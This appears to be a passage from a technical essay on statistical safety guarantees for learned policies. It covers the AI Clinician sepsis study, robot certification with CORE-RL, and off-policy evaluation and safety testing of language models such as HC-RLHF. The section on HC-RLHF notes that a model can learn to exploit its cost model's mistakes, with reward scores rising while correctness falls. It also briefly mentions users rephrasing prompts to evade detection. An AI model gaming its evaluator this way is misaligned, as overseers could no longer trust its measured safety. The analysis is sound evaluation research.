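A safety problem can go unnoticed in the same way. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that controls a simulated four-legged robot. The policy exceeded the safety limit in 99.8% of episodes but failed at its task in only 1.5%, so a bound on task success alone would have looked excellent.

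The usual remedy is to require a separate bound on each harm, as Seldonian algorithms do. Adding more terms to the reward can make outcomes worse. In sepsis, for example, there is evidence that treatments aimed at improving blood pressure or urine output can reduce long-term survival.

### The AI Clinician

All these problems affect the best-known attempt to apply high-confidence off-policy evaluation in medicine. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy to choose fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

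Researchers built 500 versions of a treatment policy, each from a random 80% of the patient records, and evaluated each on the other 20% using weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap. They chose the version with the highest 95% lower bound. Once they had built enough versions, the best lower bound was consistently above the 95% upper bound for the doctors' policy.

Picking the highest of 500 bounds favours one that is high by chance, but the chosen policy, the AI Clinician, was then tested on a separate set of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. With survival scored as +100 and death as −100, the median bootstrap estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

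Taken literally, 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who did. That would be an extraordinary result from changing two doses, especially since, according to the paper, new treatments tried over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce sepsis deaths. These figures also count only deaths in hospital, because the second dataset didn't contain 90-day survival. In the Boston data, 11.3% of patients died in hospital but 18.9% died within 90 days, so counting only hospital deaths missed about two in five of the deaths the policy was meant to prevent.

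A few months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the AI Clinician, had shown how little data such an estimate can depend on. They used records of 19,275 patients from the same Boston database, repeatedly trained a similar policy on 80% of them, and tested it on the remaining 3,855. On average, only 25 test patients had received exactly the recommended treatment throughout, so the rest had a weight of zero. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

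One estimator, a form of weighted importance sampling, gave the highest value to a policy of never giving either drug. Only patients who received neither drug count towards that policy's estimate, and doctors withhold both drugs mainly from patients who are less ill.

To avoid weights of zero, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a version of their policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. If the 1% is divided equally among the other 24 actions, the policy is about 2,400 times as likely to take the recommended action as any one alternative, so one disagreement can still nearly eliminate a patient from the estimate.

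As further evidence, they reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses doctors gave. So patients who received much more than the recommended dose tended to be the sickest, whichever policy made the recommendation.

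Jeter, Josef and colleagues also objected that giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of their runs (*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that this comparison is invalid because the estimator discards everyone who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest patients (*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019). They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

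The explanation is right, but it confirms that the estimator can rate a dangerous policy highly, and it doesn't show which patients dominated the AI Clinician's own estimate. According to the reply, doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That is reasonable coverage for one decision, but the weights depend on whole sequences of decisions. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each decision, they would agree at all 13 decisions for about one patient in 8,000.

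The reply also reports that the learned model predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy, compared with the actual 22.5%. This tests the model's predictions only for the doctors' policy, and its predictions for a different policy could still be wrong.

More worryingly, the original paper shows that the AI's certified advantage depended on how the doctors' behaviour probabilities were estimated. The researchers kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different groupings of patients. The AI's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases. In the other third or so, a different and apparently reasonable way of summarising the same charts removed the advantage.

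In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said that it needed prospective testing. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such recommendations, still treated it as an open question whether clinicians working with AI can outperform clinicians alone. Researchers are still examining such policies, as in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), which appeared at a medical informatics conference that November. The off-policy estimates for the AI Clinician justified further study but were not strong evidence that it would save lives.

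### Equal averages and different worst cases

Even when all the assumptions hold, a bound on a policy's mean return gives little information about how one patient will fare. Suppose the return is a health score between 0 and 1. Under policy A, every patient scores 0.80. Under policy B, 80% of patients score 1 and 20% score 0. Both policies have a mean return of 0.80, but the worst-off tenth of patients average 0.80 under A and 0 under B.

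Researchers call that average the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. A quantile is another way to describe bad outcomes. The 10% quantile is the score that 10% of patients fall at or below.

Chandak and colleagues bound these measures, and others, by first bounding the whole distribution of returns. Write F(x) for the probability that the return under π_e is at most x. They estimate it by

F̂(x) = (1/n) × (sum of the weights of trajectories with a return of at most x).

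This is ordinary importance sampling, except that the outcome is 1 if the return is at most x and 0 otherwise.

1. Choose several levels of x and compute a confidence interval for F at each, dividing δ among them.
2. Extend the intervals to every other level. F can't decrease as x increases, so if F(0.5) is at most 0.10, then F(0.4) is too.
3. For each measure of interest, find its lowest and highest values over all the distributions that fit within the resulting band.

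Suppose the band shows that at most 5% of patients score 0.25 or less, at most 10% score 0.50 or less, and at most 30% score 0.75 or less. In the worst case consistent with these limits, 5% of patients score 0, 5% score about 0.25, 20% score about 0.50, and 70% score about 0.75. The mean is then at least 0.6375, the median at least 0.75, and the average of the worst tenth at least 0.125. All three bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ because they come from the same band, so the hospital doesn't need to divide δ again among the measures.

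In tests that included a simulator of type 1 diabetes, these bounds on the mean were competitive with the capped bound from 2015, even though they also covered the rest of the distribution. Measures that depend on rare outcomes, such as CVaR and the variance, needed more data than the median. Like the capped bound, the method uses whole-trajectory importance weights, so it has the same difficulty with long horizons.

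### Intervals for one patient's outcome

A confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards a single point as data accumulate. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next patient's outcome, so it remains wide if outcomes really do vary. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, construct such intervals from logged data for problems with one decision. Their guarantee has two probabilities:

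P( P(next outcome is in the interval, given the data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of datasets give a rule whose intervals contain at least 90% of future outcomes. A simpler guarantee of 90% average coverage across datasets would allow a particular hospital's rule to have much lower coverage.

To apply the method when π_b is known, the hospital first discards records until the rest look as though π_e had produced them. In the earlier example, doctors gave the high dose to 100 of 1,000 patients, and the new policy would give it to half. The hospital keeps all 100 high-dose records and a random ninth of the 900 low-dose records, which leaves about 100 of each.

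The method uses half of these 200 records to predict a range of outcomes for each patient from the chart. It then widens or narrows all the ranges by the same amount until at most 4 of the other 100 outcomes fall outside them. The limit is 4 rather than 10 because, if the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer misses would be only 2.4%. The chance of seeing 5 or fewer would be 5.8%, which is above δ. With fewer than 29 records for this last step, the method can't give a finite interval.

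Treating a whole trajectory as a single decision would leave very few records. In the example with ten decisions and a largest weight of 357, only about 28 of 10,000 trajectories would remain after the first step.

These intervals are useful for outcomes such as blood pressure or length of stay, but they add little when the outcome is whether the patient survives. If 80% of patients survive, an interval with 90% coverage generally has to include both survival and death. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so the outcomes the intervals miss could be concentrated in one group.

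### Guarantees from simulators and sampled tasks

If a good simulator exists, an evaluator can run the policy as many times as needed and avoid importance weights. CORE-RL is a procedure for doing this when a company buys a policy from a supplier and can't see how it works. The evaluator counts an episode as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if it exceeds a safety budget. The policy passes if an upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

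GS and colleagues trained four policies for each of three simulated robots and ran 10,000 episodes in each setting, with an overall confidence level of 90%. Without added noise, only 2 of the 12 policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that penalises unsafe behaviour. The table shows TRPO-Lagrangian's results on all three robots.

| Robot | Task failures | Safety violations | Either | Upper bound | Result |
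|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | pass |
| Point | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | pass |
| Car | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | fail |

The car's policy failed the test even though its observed failure rate was below 5%, because 10,000 episodes were not enough to show that its true failure rate is also below 5%.

They then repeated the tests with noise in the policy's observations and actions. The point robot's policy still passed with 10% noise in its actions alone, but with 10% Gaussian noise in both, it failed in 68% of episodes. The certificate covers only the noise levels they tested, not the levels in between or other kinds of disturbance. They list testing in a real deployment as future work.

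The bounds on average reward are much less useful. One policy had an average reward of 26.45 but a lower bound of −273.54. Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of 300 here only if the assumed range of returns is about 20,000. A narrower range, if justified, or an inequality that uses the variance would have given a far better bound from the same episodes.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* addresses a policy that will be deployed in an environment it hasn't seen, such as a new warehouse. The evaluator samples n tasks from some distribution, runs the policy m times in each, and computes a lower bound on its value for each task. The method combines these bounds to guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy's value will reach a chosen threshold in at least a certain share of new tasks.

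In one experiment, a robot had to cross one of two slippery bridges. The experiment used 200 sampled tasks with different slip probabilities, 1,000 runs per task, and a confidence level of 99%. By the paper's formula, if all 200 lower bounds meet the threshold, the policy is certified for about 93% of new tasks. The figure would be about 98% if the policy's values in the 200 tasks were known exactly and didn't have to be estimated. Other experiments varied the mass and size of simulated walking robots, or gave a robot different instructions about which zones to visit and avoid. In every case, the certified share was below the share measured from 10 million runs, and it was usually close.

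The certificate doesn't depend on how complicated the tasks are, but the new task must come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. In another example from the paper, a robot has to take five steps and may slip at each one with probability p, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵. If p is below 0.05 in every sampled warehouse, the robot succeeds at least 77% of the time in each. In a warehouse with p = 0.2, it succeeds only 33% of the time, and no number of additional samples from the original warehouses would reveal this.

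The paper leaves such shifts to future work. A simple correction is to assume a limit on the shift, as with an abrupt change in logged data. If the probability of any set of tasks changes by at most 0.05, a certified share of 93% falls to 88%. The evaluator would need evidence for that limit from the places where the robot will work.

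## Can these bounds be given for language models?

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and from it the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. The return might be a person's rating of the finished reply, or 1 if the reply solves a problem and 0 if it doesn't.

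An evaluator can also treat a unit larger than a token as the action, which shortens the horizon but often does not change the importance weight.

| Action | Horizon | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Number of tokens in the reply | One ratio per token, multiplied together |
| A whole reply | 1 | The same product |
| An agent's step, such as a search or a click | Number of steps in the task | One ratio per token over all the steps |
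| A coarse choice, such as whether to use a tool | Number of turns | One ratio per turn, between a few options |

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) treat the whole reply as one action because the reward arrives only at the end. The problem then formally has a single decision, but the importance weight is as large as when each token is treated as an action.

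### A weight over 200 tokens

Suppose that two next tokens are plausible at every position in a 200-token reply. The old model, π_b, picks each with probability 0.5, and the new one, π_e, picks one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. Each token in a logged reply multiplies the importance weight by 1.2 if it is the more likely one under π_e, and by 0.8 otherwise.

A typical logged reply contains 100 preferred tokens and has a weight of 1.2^100 × 0.8^100, or about 0.017. A typical reply from the new model would contain 120 and have a weight of about 56. More than half of the new model's replies would contain at least 120 preferred tokens, but only 0.3% of the old model's do.

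The table shows how many logged replies the main term of Bernstein's inequality requires for a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, with returns between 0 and 1.

| Probability of the preferred token under π_e | Second moment of the weight, 200 tokens | Replies needed, 200 tokens | Replies needed, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.08 | 2,600 | 5,300 |
| 0.55 | 7.3 | 17,500 | 1 trillion |
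| 0.60 | 2,551 | 6.1 million | 3 × 10^37 |

Real models are nearly certain of many tokens, and the probability ratios for those tokens stay close to 1, so the example probably overstates the problem for a given length. Still, importance sampling is realistic only for a slightly altered model or for short replies. Ratios of visit frequencies don't help, because the state is the whole text so far and two replies that have diverged never return to the same state. A company that uses someone else's model through an interface often can't see the token probabilities.

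### PAC rates for training

None of the PAC rates described earlier gives a usable number for training a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible 200-token replies, so any rate that depends on the number of states or actions is too large to use. Knowing the transitions exactly (each token is added to the text) and being able to restart training from any prompt don't solve this. Li's lower bound for agnostic learning holds even with a simulator, and it uses the number of policies instead of the number of states. A network with 3 billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(48 billion) policies.

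Supervised learning bounds depend only on the logarithm of that number, but they still require too much data. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require about 6.7 trillion labelled comparisons to guarantee that such a network's measured accuracy at predicting people's preferences is within 0.05 of its true accuracy, whatever parameters training produces. Networks often generalise much better than this counting argument predicts, and it can't explain why.

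Rates based on coverage look more suitable, since training usually starts from a model that already writes sensible replies. However, the coverage coefficient here is a ratio of reply probabilities, so it can be as large as the importance weights. These rates also require realizability, which is hard to check for a neural network, and an algorithm that reliably finds the best policy for its data, which gradient-based training isn't guaranteed to do. A guarantee for the finished model doesn't require any of these conditions.

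### A safety test for a finished model

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Chittepu and colleagues' method, HC-RLHF, adds a safety test on held-out data, of the kind that Seldonian algorithms use.

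1. Train a reward model on people's judgements of which reply is more helpful, and a separate cost model on their judgements of which is more harmful.
2. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
3. On the training set, maximise the reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Require the average cost plus a safety margin to be at most a threshold τ. The margin is twice the one that the final test will use, plus four times the one for a single training batch.
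4. Run the resulting candidate on the test prompts, score its replies with the cost model, and return it only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is at most τ.

The pessimism in step 3 only makes the candidate more likely to pass. The guarantee comes from step 4, which tests the candidate directly by having the cost model score the candidate's own replies. This test needs no importance weights, and the length of a reply doesn't matter. A hospital can't test a treatment policy this way because it would have to try the policy on patients, but a reply to a stored prompt harms nobody if only an evaluator reads it.

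The experiments with HC-RLHF used three models that are small by current standards, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, with δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test points. With that many points, the t-test's margin is only 2% of the standard deviation of the costs. In 30 trials with the smallest model, each using 1,000 resampled training points, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost was above the threshold of 0. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only 4% of the time. But every candidate passed its test, so the trials provide little evidence about whether the test would reject a model whose average cost was too high.

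They also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost without a safety margin or a final test. With LLaMA3.2-3B, 72,000 training samples and one trial per threshold, both methods met thresholds of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's added caution didn't make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4-class judge rated HC-RLHF's reply more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated HC-RLHF's reply more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

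### What the test certifies

The certified statement is narrow. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model that HC-RLHF returns satisfies

E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ τ,

where x is a prompt from the same distribution as the test prompts, y is the model's reply and C is the learned cost model. Even this is approximate, because the bound comes from Student's t-test. The paper's appendix gives an exact version based on Hoeffding's inequality, for costs with a known range.

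The certified cost is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns only from comparisons. If one reply's cost is 2 higher than another's, the model predicts that people will call it the more harmful one 88% of the time. Adding 10 to every cost changes none of these predictions, so the comparisons don't determine what a cost of 0 means. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful replies above 0 and those of harmless replies below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave those terms out, so their thresholds are hard to translate into an amount of harm. The bound also covers only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally produce a very harmful reply.

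I think the most serious problem with any method like this is that the candidate is trained to satisfy the same cost model that is later used to test it.

Testing a candidate on held-out prompts can show whether it has overfitted its training prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that a learned score can diverge from the real outcome. They had three models write N replies to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and kept the reply that a reward model scored highest. As N rose, the scores of the chosen replies kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

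People, rather than a cost model, could judge the test replies. If they found no harmful reply among 4,000, the harmful share would be below about 1 in 1,700 at 90% confidence. That bound would still apply only to prompts like those tested. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and that harmful prompts may become more common, but they leave such shifts to future work.

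### Reusing human labels from an older model

Human judgements are expensive, and the ones an organisation already has usually concern an older model. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use them to evaluate a new model. Other language models first judge the new model's replies. The method then corrects their average score using the old replies, for which it can compare the judges with people:

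estimate = (average judge score on new replies) + (weighted average of human score − judge score on old replies).

A standard doubly robust estimate uses importance weights in the second term. For long replies, nearly all of these weights are close to zero, so the correction usually is too. OTROPE instead represents each prompt and reply as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and gives more weight to old replies that resemble new ones. It finds the weights by optimal transport, which minimises the total distance that points must move to turn one collection into another.

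The table shows the average error in estimating a model's win rate against other models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The doubly robust method used a classifier to estimate its ratios because the true probabilities were unavailable.

| Target | OTROPE | Doubly robust | One stronger judge, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.153 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.010 | 0.065 | 0.228 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed with human replies | 0.071 | 0.129 | 0.164 |

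OTROPE gives an estimate but no confidence bound. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value if the old replies cover the same range of meanings as the new ones and the judges' errors vary smoothly with meaning. Convergence can be slow. If the replies vary in ten independent ways, halving one term of the error takes 1,024 times as many labels.

The last row of the table used 1,600 human labels. The same number of labels on the target's own replies would typically give an error of about 0.01, and Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% lower bound 0.031 below their mean. OTROPE is therefore most useful when new labels can't be obtained.

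### Keeping the weights small

Some changes to a language model have small importance weights however long the replies are. Choosing the best of N replies is one. If a reply scores higher than a share F of the model's other replies to that prompt, and there are no ties, its weight is

N × F^(N−1).

With N = 8, a reply that beats 90% of the others has a weight of 3.8, and one that beats half of them has a weight of 0.06. No weight can exceed N, and the second moment is N²/(2N − 1), which is about 4.3 for N = 8 and 128 for N = 256. An evaluator can estimate F by sampling and scoring more replies, without knowing any token probabilities.

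Schweisthal and colleagues combine these weights with a doubly robust correction. In synthetic tests, their 95% intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time for N = 8 and 94.0% for N = 256, though the intervals for N = 256 were almost nine times as wide. They also compute lower bounds on the improvement over a single reply for several values of N at once, and keep N = 1 if none of the bounds is positive. The chance of choosing a harmful N is then at most the stated level, but only as the number of records grows, so the guarantee is approximate.

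One can also force the weights to be small. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe model π₀ and a new model π, and use a policy proportional to

min( π(y|x), β × π₀(y|x) ).

The system draws a reply from the new model and always keeps it if its ratio π/π₀ is at most β. Otherwise, it keeps the reply with probability β divided by the ratio. To choose β, the method reweights data from the safe model to estimate the risk at each value, from smallest to largest, and stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit. In the 200-token example, with β = 2, the system would keep only about one in 28 of the new model's typical replies.

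This comes with a different kind of finite-sample guarantee. It limits the expected loss averaged over possible sets of calibration data, plus a term for how much β depends on any single record. One unlucky dataset could therefore lead to a policy whose expected loss is well above the limit. The proof also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments approximate them. The language model used to test policy control had 14 million parameters and wrote sequences of 32 tokens that stood in for biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its sequences soon broke the rules for a valid molecule, and the method kept that share near the chosen limit.

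### Agents and learned world models

An agent acts in several steps and sees the result of each one, so stored prompts are not enough to test it. A test of a web agent, for example, must also supply the page that appears after each click. A sandbox can do this for some tasks, but testing on a live website may cost money or make irreversible changes.

In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a system, ADWM, to simulate the environment from logs of other agents. ADWM turns each observation into a list of numbers. The agent reads it and chooses an action. A diffusion model then generates the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, and another network predicts the reward. The estimated value is the average total reward over many simulated runs.

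Importance sampling was unlikely to work well on these tasks, which included online shopping and household chores in a text game, because the weight of a single trajectory could differ from 1 by a factor of up to e^35, or about 1.6 quadrillion. Across six settings, the rank correlation between estimated and true values averaged 0.82 for ADWM and −0.61 for importance sampling.

These rankings cover only five policies in most settings, and ten in one. Most of the policies were versions of the same agent that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, which are easier to rank than two good agents. The interval for one of the correlations ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Liu and colleagues don't test whether the estimated values themselves are accurate, and they give no bound on the overall error.

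There is also reason to expect bias, because ADWM steers its simulated observations towards ones that would make the agent's later actions likely. In a real environment, the next page depends on what the agent has done, not on what it will do later. The steering improved the ranking in the shopping task, where the correlation was 0.90 with it and 0.30 without it. But a simulator that favours familiar situations could make an agent look better than it is.

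### Logs in which users chose the model

Companies also have ratings from real conversations, but users often choose which model to talk to. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate it highly. A difference between two models' average ratings would therefore partly reflect differences between their users, just as a difference between two treatments' results in hospital records can partly reflect how ill the patients were.

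Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment, together with replays of each model on stored prompts, is enough to remove this bias. The experiment assigns models to users at random, which shows the average rating people give each output for a given prompt. The replays show which outputs each model would produce. Averaging the ratings over a model's outputs gives the model's value. The large log of users' own choices isn't needed, though it can reduce the noise in the estimate.

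The proof assumes that the rating depends on the model only through its output, and that the experiment includes outputs like those in the replays. It also assumes that a user's hidden traits affect the output only through the recorded prompt. This last assumption is reasonable for one reply, but in a longer conversation the user's next message also depends on those traits, and the replay would need a made-up message in its place.

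The researchers tested several estimators on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models, using artificially generated logs and experiments. They measured each estimator's regret, the average loss from recommending the model that looked best for each article.

| Randomised ratings | Experiment only | Experiment pooled with 2,000 logged ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |

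The log helped only when the experiment was very small. The log on its own also scored 0.0128, so its bias can't have had much effect on accuracy in this benchmark. The theorem establishes what can be learned from the data in principle, and the estimators give values without a finite-sample bound. For an exact bound, a company could apply Hoeffding's inequality to the randomised ratings alone, but a half-width of 0.05 would require about 600 ratings for each model.

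### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applies off-policy evaluation to a deployed system. Seven students talked to a language model about their health data and rated 280 of its 350 replies. Ozolcer and Bae left the language model unchanged and evaluated only two choices per turn: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer briefly or in detail. Because this left only eight possible actions, the weights rarely grew large, and fewer than 0.3% reached the cap of 50.

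A policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one scored 0.044, with an overlapping interval from −0.045 to 0.198. The ranking also depends on the weights used in the total, which differ between users with high and low health literacy. Always using a tool scored lower than never using one on both the unweighted objective measure (0.229 against 0.328) and user satisfaction (−0.654 against −0.623).

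The average also hid a group that the policy seemed to harm. For users with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. The study divided seven people into four groups, so that result may come from a single student. The intervals are approximate, and the researchers had to estimate the system's action probabilities. Because some rewards were negative, capping the weights could make an estimate too high or too low. Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision and don't claim to have estimated the value of a whole conversation.
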